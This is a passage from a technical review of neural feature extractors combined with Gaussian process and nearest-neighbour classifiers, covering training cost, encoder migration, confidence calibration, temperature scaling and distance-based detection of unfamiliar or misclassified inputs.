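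On CIFAR-10, the method took 17 seconds per pass through the training data, compared with 47 for standard deep kernel learning with inducing points. Their accuracies were 94.8% and 94.3%, a difference about as large as the variation between runs. Increasing the grid from 5 to 1,025 points raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which suggests that a dense grid isn't needed on this dataset. On CIFAR-100, the method took about four times as long to train as an ordinary softmax network (36 seconds per pass, compared with 9) and twice as long to make predictions.

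The additive design also can't represent interactions between features, because it sums functions of one feature each. The feature-by-feature Brownian kernel has the same limitation. SIKA-GP trains its extractor jointly with the Gaussian process, so the network can learn features that don't need such interactions, but this isn't possible with a frozen encoder.

Stephenson (2026), in *Scalable Gaussian process inference via neural feature maps*, removes the large matrix in a different way. The kernel is the plain inner product of $p$ learned features, so the kernel matrix is $\Phi\Phi^\top$, where $\Phi$ has one row per training example. The mean prediction for a query with features $\phi$ can then be written as

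$$\mu = \phi^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\Phi^\top t ,$$

which requires inverting a matrix of only $p \times p$ numbers. The system can build $\Phi^\top\Phi$ by adding up contributions from one batch at a time, so the time grows linearly with the number of examples and the memory for the matrix doesn't grow at all.

Stephenson compared the method on standard tabular datasets with an inducing-point classifier and a nearest-neighbour method that fits a small Gaussian process to each query's nearest training examples. The new method trained and predicted faster than both on the classification tasks and was the most accurate overall. The inducing-point classifier ran out of memory on the two largest datasets, which have half a million and four million examples. On the larger one, the nearest-neighbour method was the most accurate.

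Much of this speed comes from replacing the kernel decision rule with a linear head. The formula for $\mu$ is ridge regression on the features, though the head also gives a variance. That variance can vanish as data accumulate, the weakness that van Amersfoort and colleagues found in random features.

### Changing the encoder

Feature vectors from different encoders are not comparable, even if they have the same length, because a given dimension need not represent the same thing in both. To switch to a better encoder, the operator of a memory bank has to re-encode every stored example and rebuild the search index. At 1,000 images per second, re-encoding takes 21 minutes for ImageNet and more than eleven days for a billion images. It also requires the original images, so an operator who has deleted them can't change the encoder. A linear head needs retraining on the new features too, but a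 sample of the data may be enough.

Vejendla (2025), in *Drift-Adapter*, proposed postponing the re-encoding of stored data by training a small adapter that converts each new query vector into the old encoder's space, so that the old index can stay in use. In tests on text collections and on an upgrade of a CLIP image model, the adapter achieved 95% to 99% of the retrieval quality of full re-encoding and added less than ten microseconds per query.

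Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Bill Falls*, object that the relevant comparison is with the old encoder, since an operator can always keep using it. In one test, they replaced a small text encoder, MiniLM, with a better one, bge-base, and the share of relevant passages among the top ten results rose from 83.4% to 88.1%. An adapter therefore had to reach 94.7% of the new encoder's quality to match the old one, and the best of five kinds reached 64%. Across 15 pairs of encoders for text and code, adapters beat the old encoder on only one pair, two models of the same family, and by less than half a percentage point. Vejendla's figures come from different upgrades, so these results don't contradict them, but an adapter that reaches 95% of the new encoder's quality can still be worse than no upgrade.

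Zhao and colleagues had more success with re-ranking. The old index retrieves 50 candidates for each query, the new encoder processes any that it hasn't already encoded, and the system ranks them by their new vectors. In the MiniLM example, this came within 0.2 percentage points of the new encoder's quality after re-encoding 26% of a million passages. With 25 candidates, the share re-encoded fell to 15% and the loss in quality rose to 0.9 points. Each query has to wait for the encoding, which took between 31 and 187 milliseconds for 50 passages on one graphics processor. The method spreads out the work but doesn't reduce it, because the operator must still re-encode everything before retiring the old index.

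An operator can predict the cost of re-ranking before starting. If $m$ queries each draw $K$ candidates from a bank of $N$ examples, the expected share of the bank that needs encoding is at most

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{K}{N}\right)^m .$$

For 6,980 queries, 50 candidates and a million passages, this gives 29.5%, while the measured shares were between 25.4% and 26.5%. The difference comes largely from hubs, which appear among the candidates for many queries but need encoding only once.

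Once the new vectors exist, the operator may not have to rebuild the graph index from scratch. *Standardized Tolerance for Adaptive Reuse and Repair* (2026) describes a method that keeps the old HNSW graph, puts the link lengths under the old and new encoders on a common scale, and compares them for each link. It searches for new links only around vectors where some link no longer fits. This makes rebuilding the index faster, but all the data must still be re-encoded.

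These migration studies measure whether a search finds relevant documents, not whether a vote gives the right label. Voting might be less affected by a poor adapter, because any neighbour of the right class counts towards the correct label. A proper test would compare votes made with the adapter and with the old encoder on labelled examples. It would use the full bank, because Zhao and colleagues found that quality differences measured on a million passages did not reliably carry over to the full collection of 8.8 million.

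## Calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs

A classifier's reported confidence of 80% can mislead in two ways. On familiar inputs, the classifier may be right much more or less than 80% of the time. On an unfamiliar input, such as a photograph of a class it has never seen, 80% is too high whichever label it chooses. Rescaling the confidence can correct the first problem, but detecting unfamiliar inputs also requires a score that differs between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

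### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence and compares each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big| .$$

Researchers often use 15 bins. Here is an example with 100 predictions and three bins:

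| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–60% | 20 | 50% | 55% | 1 point |
| 60–80% | 30 | 70% | 60% | 3 points |
| 80–100% | 50 | 94% | 84% | 5 points |

The classifier's ECE is 9 percentage points. It is right 71 times out of 100, so it could reduce its ECE to zero by giving every answer a confidence of 71%, but that confidence would be useless for deciding which answers to check. Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration*, make the same point with a tumour classifier that gives all its "malignant" answers one fixed confidence and all its "benign" answers another.

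Measuring how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones therefore requires a second measure. A common choice is the AUROC, the probability that a random right answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one. Random confidence scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average. The same measure works for detection, with familiar and unfamiliar inputs in place of right and wrong answers.

### Why vote shares are not probabilities

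The share of neighbours that vote for a label can be a poor estimate of the label's probability, partly because the share is coarse. With ten neighbours, it has only 11 possible values, so a plain vote can't produce a confidence of 85% or 99%.

A class with no votes gets a probability of zero. If it is the true class, the log loss (the negative logarithm of the true label's probability) is infinite for that example, and so is the average over the whole test set. A class can easily get no votes, because if 5% of the examples around a query belong to it, ten random neighbours will include none of them 60% of the time.

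A class with no votes among the nearest neighbours gets a probability of zero. Giving every class an extra vote prevents this, but works badly with many classes. When all ten neighbours vote for the same class, the extra votes lower its probability from 100% to 55% if there are ten classes, and to 1.1% if there are a thousand. Much smaller extra votes lower it less. Mixing the vote with the softmax output, as nearest-neighbour language models do, also avoids zero probabilities.

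The winning label's share of the neighbours' votes tends to overstate its chance of being correct when the classes are close. If two labels are equally common around a query, the leading label among ten neighbours gets 62% of the votes on average but is right only half the time. The share can also be too low. In the UC Merced experiment, with ten stored images per class and 20 neighbours, no label could get more than 50% of an unweighted vote, even if the classifier was always right.

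Vote shares also don't reflect how far away the neighbours are. In the four-point example from the first section, the queries at (1, 0.9) and (100, 90) each get a label by two votes out of three, even though the second query is far from every stored point.

Weighting the votes by distance can make this worse. The kernel average with weights $e^{-\lVert u-v\rVert^2}$ gives the nearby query a confidence of 84% and the distant one almost exactly 100%. All the weights are tiny for the distant query, but dividing them by their sum makes them add up to one, and nearly all of that total falls on the slightly closer A points.

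### The voting temperature

In softmax voting, the temperature $\tau$ strongly affects the confidence. Take the earlier query with three A neighbours at a distance of 0.1 and six B neighbours at 0.3:

| Temperature $\tau$ | Share for A | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 99.99% | A |
| 0.07 | 90% | A |
| 0.1 | 79% | A |
| 0.2 | 58% | A |
| 0.5 | 43% | B |

The neighbours are the same in every row, so the 90% at the common setting of $\tau = 0.07$ partly reflects the choice of $\tau$. Researchers usually choose $\tau$ for accuracy, and the most accurate value may not give the best calibration.

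Changing $\tau$ can also change the label. To adjust only the confidence, one can fix $\tau$, then raise each class's share to the power $1/T$ and renormalise. With $T = 2$, A's share falls from 90% to 75% and the label stays the same. A share of zero stays zero, so this adjustment doesn't solve the problem of absent classes.

### Recalibration on held-out data

Recalibration uses labelled examples to estimate how accuracy varies with confidence. These examples must be outside both the network's training set and the memory bank. For a plain vote among ten neighbours, a simple method is to count how often winners with a given number of votes are right. If 200 held-out queries have a winner with seven votes and 164 of those winners are right, the system should report 82% confidence for such votes instead of 70%.

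For a softmax output, the standard method is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed in 2017. It divides all the class scores by one constant $T$, chosen on held-out data:

$$p = \text{softmax}(s/T).$$

In the first section's cat example, $T = 2$ lowers the confidence in the wrong label from 87% to 70% without changing the label.

Temperature scaling has only one parameter and takes almost no computation, so it is the natural baseline for a hybrid meant to improve confidence estimates. With more than two classes, it can also change which of two inputs has the higher confidence. Suppose one input's top logit is 0.8 above its only serious competitor, while another's is 1.6 above each of two competitors. Their confidences are 69% and 71%, but dividing the logits by $T = 2$ changes these to 60% and 53%. A study that compares a new score only with the unscaled softmax output may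 therefore overstate the new score's advantage, even if it compares only how the scores rank inputs.

A kernel rule can do the recalibration itself. *Taking a Step Back with KCal* (2022) compresses the penultimate features with a learned map, then applies a kernel classifier that uses held-out examples. It reports better accuracy and calibration than earlier methods and proves that the probabilities approach full calibration as the held-out set grows. Held-out examples are a sensible choice because a network often separates its own training examples more cleanly than new ones. The system has to store the whole held-out set.

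### Lowering confidence far from the data

A single temperature treats familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike. Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, replace it with one that depends on the input:

$$T(x) = w_0 + \sum_l w_l\, s_l(x), \qquad w_l \ge 0 .$$

Here $s_l(x)$ is the distance from the input to its $k$-th nearest training example at layer $l$, with feature vectors scaled to length one. For example, with one layer, $w_0 = 1$ and $w_1 = 2$, an input at a distance of 0.3 gets a temperature of 1.6 and one at a distance of 1 gets a temperature of 3. With the cat picture's scores, the top class would have 76% confidence at the lower temperature and 61% at the higher one.

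The method learns its weights only from familiar held-out images. If images farther from the training data are misclassified more often, it learns to assign them lower confidence, and it extends this relation to greater distances.

Tomani and colleagues tested 12 networks on clean images and on images with corruptions, such as noise and blur, at five levels. The table gives the ECE in percentage points, averaged over all levels, for five of the networks and for all 12.

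| Network | Softmax | Temperature scaling | With distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 19.3 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 34.4 | 11.5 | 6.5 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-169 | 13.3 | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| ImageNet, BiT-M | 11.7 | 7.2 | 4.4 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B | 3.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| Average of all 12 | 18.1 | 7.3 | 6.1 |

Temperature scaling alone provided about nine-tenths of the total improvement, though adding distances improved on it for every network. Three networks account for two-thirds of the extra gain from distances. On the ViT-B vision transformer, neither method beat the original softmax output. Distances changed the ECE on clean images by less than half a point for the six networks with published differences.

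The gain in detecting unfamiliar classes was also small. Tomani and colleagues tested the DenseNet on photographs from 200 classes that are not in ImageNet. The AUROC for distinguishing them from ImageNet images was 0.849 with temperature scaling and 0.855 with distances.

One reason may be that the temperature has an upper limit, because two vectors of length one are at most 2 apart. Even for the most unfamiliar input, one class may therefore still have a clearly higher probability than the others. *Density-Softmax* (2023) avoids this limit by multiplying the class scores by an estimate of how dense the training data are around the feature vector. As the density approaches zero, so do all the scores, and the class probabilities become equal.

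Approximate search seems accurate enough for such corrections. *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) found that two approximate methods gave about the same calibration as exact search, because the density estimate varies smoothly and small errors in distance hardly affect it. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) extends the idea to 3D object detection. It makes temperature scaling depend on density, as well as two other recalibration methods: Platt scaling, which also shifts the scores, and isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing step function.

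### Distance-based warnings

Instead of correcting the confidence, a system can report a separate warning score. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, proposed the trust score, which checks a classifier's label against the nearest examples of each class:

1. Within each class, remove a chosen fraction of the examples that lie in the sparsest regions, since these may be outliers or labelling errors.
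2. Measure the distance from the query to the nearest remaining example of the predicted class.
3. Measure the distance to the nearest remaining example of any other class, and divide it by the distance from step 2.

Without the filtering, the trust score is the inverse of the ratio that CONFIDE uses with $k = 1$. In the four-point example, the trained linear head's label A for the query at (1, 0.9) gets a trust score of 0.14, a clear warning, whereas label B would get 7.1. At (100, 90), either label scores about 1, as it would for a query halfway between two familiar classes, so the trust score can't distinguish an ambiguous input from an unfamiliar one.

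Jiang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier on inputs with high trust scores and probably disagrees with it on inputs with low ones. Even the best possible classifier makes mistakes where classes overlap, so a high score doesn't guarantee a right answer.

Jiang and colleagues found that the trust score identified right and wrong answers better than the classifier's own confidence on small tabular datasets. It helped little or not at all on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, and they call the CIFAR-100 result essentially negative. The advantage also shrank as the classifier became more accurate. They didn't compare the trust score with recalibrated confidence because, they argue, recalibration usually preserves the ranking of inputs by confidence. Temperature scaling does preserve it with two classes, but can change it with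 ten or a hundred.

Another warning score uses the distance to the $k$-th nearest stored example, whatever its label, as Sun and colleagues proposed for penultimate-layer features in 2022. Using the $k$-th neighbour instead of the first prevents one odd stored example from making a strange input look familiar. Scaling the vectors to length one first discards any evidence of unfamiliarity in their lengths, as cosine distance does.

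Class-conditional distances compare the input with each class separately. The best-known version uses the Mahalanobis distance, which Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, write as

$$d_c(x) = (z - m_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - m_c),$$

where $m_c$ is the average feature vector of class $c$ and the matrix $\Sigma$ describes how features vary within classes. The distance counts a deviation of 1 heavily in a feature that normally varies by 0.1, and hardly at all in one that varies by 10. The warning score is the distance to the nearest class. This method needs only one average per class and one shared matrix, not a memory bank, but it assumes that every class has the same shape and roughly follows a normal distribution.

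Kim and Yoon add the variance of the distances across classes. A familiar input is usually close to one class and far from the others, for example at distances of 1, 9, 9 and 9, which have a variance of 12. An unfamiliar one might have distances of 6, 8, 8 and 8, with a variance of 0.75. Neural collapse explains the pattern for familiar inputs. The pattern is weaker in vision transformers with 768 features, because a thousand evenly spaced class averages require at least 999 features. Kim and Yoon report that their method had the best detection results among those they compared on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

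All these scores need a threshold, which researchers commonly set so that the system accepts 95% of familiar inputs. This can cause many false alarms. If 10 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, the system raises about 500 false alarms and catches at most 10 real cases.

### The Canary study of confident mistakes

Detecting an unknown class differs from detecting a wrong answer about a known one. A chair photographed from an odd angle belongs to a familiar class, but the network may confidently call it something else. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, looked for neighbour distances that reveal such mistakes when softmax confidence does not. Their method, Canary, leaves the network unchanged and works as follows:

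1. Collect the feature vectors of the training images that the network classifies correctly.
2. Remove the 512 directions in which these vectors vary most, which mainly separate the classes. For a transformer with 768 features, this leaves 256 dimensions.
3. Measure the distance from the new image's remaining features to the 100th nearest stored example of the *predicted* class.
4. Convert this distance to a typicality score $s_r$, the share of correctly classified validation images that have a larger distance. Convert the softmax confidence to a similar score $s_m$, the share of those images with a confidence no higher than the new image's.
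5. Combine the two scores:

$$S = w \ln s_m + (1-w)\ln s_r .$$

If $w = 0.8$, an image with an above-average confidence score of 0.6 but a typicality of only 0.01 has a combined score of −1.33. An image with a lower confidence score of 0.4 but a typicality of 0.5 has a combined score of −0.87, so the system treats the second prediction as more reliable.

The main directions are removed because softmax confidence already uses them. Comparing the image with its predicted class instead of the whole training set raised the distance score's AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when the score was used alone, but by only about 0.2 points when Shin and Kim combined it with softmax confidence. They still recommend using the predicted class because it made the combined score more reliable on unusual natural photographs.

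Shin and Kim compared Canary with 19 other methods. The table gives each method's AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones, averaged over 77 test conditions: ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and 75 combinations of corruption type and strength.

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Distance to the $k$-th neighbour | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
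| Mahalanobis distance | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| Trust score | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.807 |
| SIRC (softmax and a residual length) | 0.847 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Canary | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

No distance score beat softmax confidence on its own, and the plain neighbour distance was no better than chance on the ViT. It may still detect unknown classes, but an image's distance from the training data is a poor predictor of whether this network labelled it correctly. SIRC, the closest competitor overall, also combines softmax with information outside the main directions, but doesn't compare the image with its predicted class.

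Canary improved on softmax by 0.1 percentage points on the ViT and 0.9 on EfficientNet-B4. Its gains tended to be larger where softmax confidence was less reliable. Shin and Kim confirmed this with two versions of the same ViT that differed only in their final training. The version with less reliable confidence gained 0.42 points, and the other gained 0.08.

Canary's main advantage is that it rarely performs worse than softmax. Its AUROC was at least as high as softmax's in 379 of 385 test conditions across five networks, and in the other six it was lower by at most 0.0002. The trust score's AUROC was as much as 0.13 below softmax's. Canary also takes little computation, adding about 50 microseconds per image, and it stores 0.6 GB for ImageNet.

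The main comparison omits temperature-scaled softmax. Temperature scaling can reorder predictions when there are a thousand classes, so it might account for part of a small gain. The 0.1-point gain on the ViT is therefore weak evidence that neighbours add something useful, while the 0.9-point gain on EfficientNet-B4 is more persuasive.

### When the features hide the difference

Distance scores fail under feature collapse, just as the variance of a Gaussian process does. If the collapse puts an unfamiliar input at (1, 0.9) in the four-point example, label B gets a trust score of 7.1 and looks well supported. A larger memory bank or a more exact search wouldn't help, because the stored vectors contain no information about how the input differs from familiar ones.

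An encoder can give different inputs the same feature vector even when there was no fault in its training. Suppose it learned to ignore colour because colour didn't matter for its original task. If someone then uses it to sort ripe from unripe fruit, a green tomato and a red one may have the same feature vector. If they do, every distance-based score will be the same for both.

Mathematical guarantees have the same limit. *Density-Softmax* proves that its predictions reflect distance from the training data in the feature space. Two inputs with the same feature vector get the same prediction, and the theorem does not guarantee that the extractor maps different inputs to different vectors.

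Searching earlier layers, as deep k-nearest neighbours does, may recover the difference. When Tomani and colleagues fitted the weight given to each layer, most of it went to a few layers, which never included the final class scores. But using every layer did not reliably improve calibration, probably because the extra weights overfitted the held-out data.

Canary can also fail without collapse. If a shifted image looks like a typical member of the wrong class, all of its features may support the wrong prediction. Shin and Kim acknowledge that their method can't detect such cases and suggest adding information from outside the feature space, such as the raw input.

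### How well calibrated are Gaussian process heads?

A Gaussian process can give badly calibrated class probabilities even though it also estimates the variance of its predictions. Tran, Bonilla and colleagues (2018) tested existing combinations of convolutional networks and Gaussian processes on CIFAR-100 in *Calibrating Deep Convolutional Gaussian Processes*. One combination was underconfident, and another, a form of deep kernel learning, was overconfident.

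Their own version replaces the network's final layers with a Gaussian process based on random features and adds Monte Carlo dropout, which averages predictions over many runs, each with random parts of the network switched off. It was better calibrated than the earlier combinations. But dropout with an ordinary output layer did about as well, so the improvement may have had little to do with the Gaussian process.

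Tran and colleagues also compared their method with ordinary networks recalibrated on held-out data, following Guo and colleagues. Their method was better on most measures, but in some settings the recalibrated networks had lower ECE. The new method's advantage was clearer on unfamiliar inputs. When networks trained on handwritten digits received letters, the recalibrated network still made many confident predictions, particularly in its deeper version. The new method made far fewer. Recalibration had adjusted the network's confidence on digits but hadn't trained it to recognise images that weren't digits.

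The CIFAR-10 experiments by Ober and colleagues, described earlier, give a more direct comparison because every decision rule started from the same trained network. The table gives the ECE in percentage points. Data augmentation here means training on randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the images.

| Training | Softmax, network trained further | Gaussian process, network frozen | Gaussian process, trained jointly |
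|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation, batches of 100 | 19 | 14 | 15 |
| No augmentation, batches of 500 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| Augmentation, batches of 100 | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| Augmentation, batches of 500 | 12 | 9 | 11 |

The Gaussian process reduced the calibration error in every row, but without augmentation the remaining 13 points is still large for a classifier that is right 79% of the time. Augmentation helped more than changing the decision rule. It halved the original softmax network's error from 18 points to 9, and no Gaussian process in the table did better. Without augmentation, averaging over many sets of network weights lowered the Gaussian process's error to 13 points but did not lower the softmax network's error from 18. This conflicts with Tran and colleagues' finding that such averaging helped an ordinary output layer just as much.

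Ober and colleagues did not try temperature scaling, which fits a single constant. In the study by Tomani and colleagues, it reduced the ECE of another ResNet-18 from 19.3 points to 5.0 on a mixture of clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The networks and test images differ, so this doesn't settle which method is better, but the fall from 19 to 14 points in Ober and colleagues' study is small by comparison.

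### Is uncertainty in the last layer enough?

A Gaussian process on fixed features ignores uncertainty about the network that produced them. Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, tested how much this matters. (This is Joseph Wilson, not the Wilson who introduced deep kernel learning.) They approximated a trained network by a function that is linear in its weights and placed a normal distribution over those weights. The result is a Gaussian process whose mean is the trained network's output.

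The kernel is the inner product of two feature vectors if only the last layer's weights are uncertain, and of two gradients if all the weights are. Each gradient measures how the output would respond to a change in each weight. In principle, the gradient kernel can detect some cases of feature collapse, because two inputs with identical final features can produce different values in earlier layers and therefore different gradients.

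In practice, the two versions performed about equally well. On nine tabular regression datasets, neither had a calibration error above 0.012. On image classification tasks up to the size of ImageNet, neither was consistently better at assigning higher uncertainty to wrong answers or unfamiliar images. Ensembles of separately trained networks did best where Wilson and colleagues could feasibly run them.

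They also fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify film reviews. The AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.842 when all the weights were treated as uncertain and 0.823 when only the last layer's were, a difference within the variation between runs. The last-layer version took 16 minutes instead of two and a half hours and used 21 GB of memory instead of 71.

Wilson and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty comes from how the network uses its features rather than from the features themselves. The results support using the version that needs less computation, but they do not fully support this explanation. Both versions start from the same trained network and consider only small changes around it, so both may miss what that network misses. Ensembles, whose members learn different features, perform strongly, which suggests that uncertainty about the features does matter.

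The study's theory also applies mainly to networks with random weights. The study found that the full version fits better in one case, when there are far more training examples than features, as with ImageNet. In smaller experiments, that advantage disappeared after training.

For classification, Wilson and colleagues avoid ECE because they consider it a flawed measure of uncertainty. They judge the methods mainly by how the variance ranks inputs, and their main comparisons do not include temperature-scaled softmax. They therefore give good reason to prefer a last-layer Gaussian process to a full-network one, but not to an ordinary classifier with a fitted temperature.
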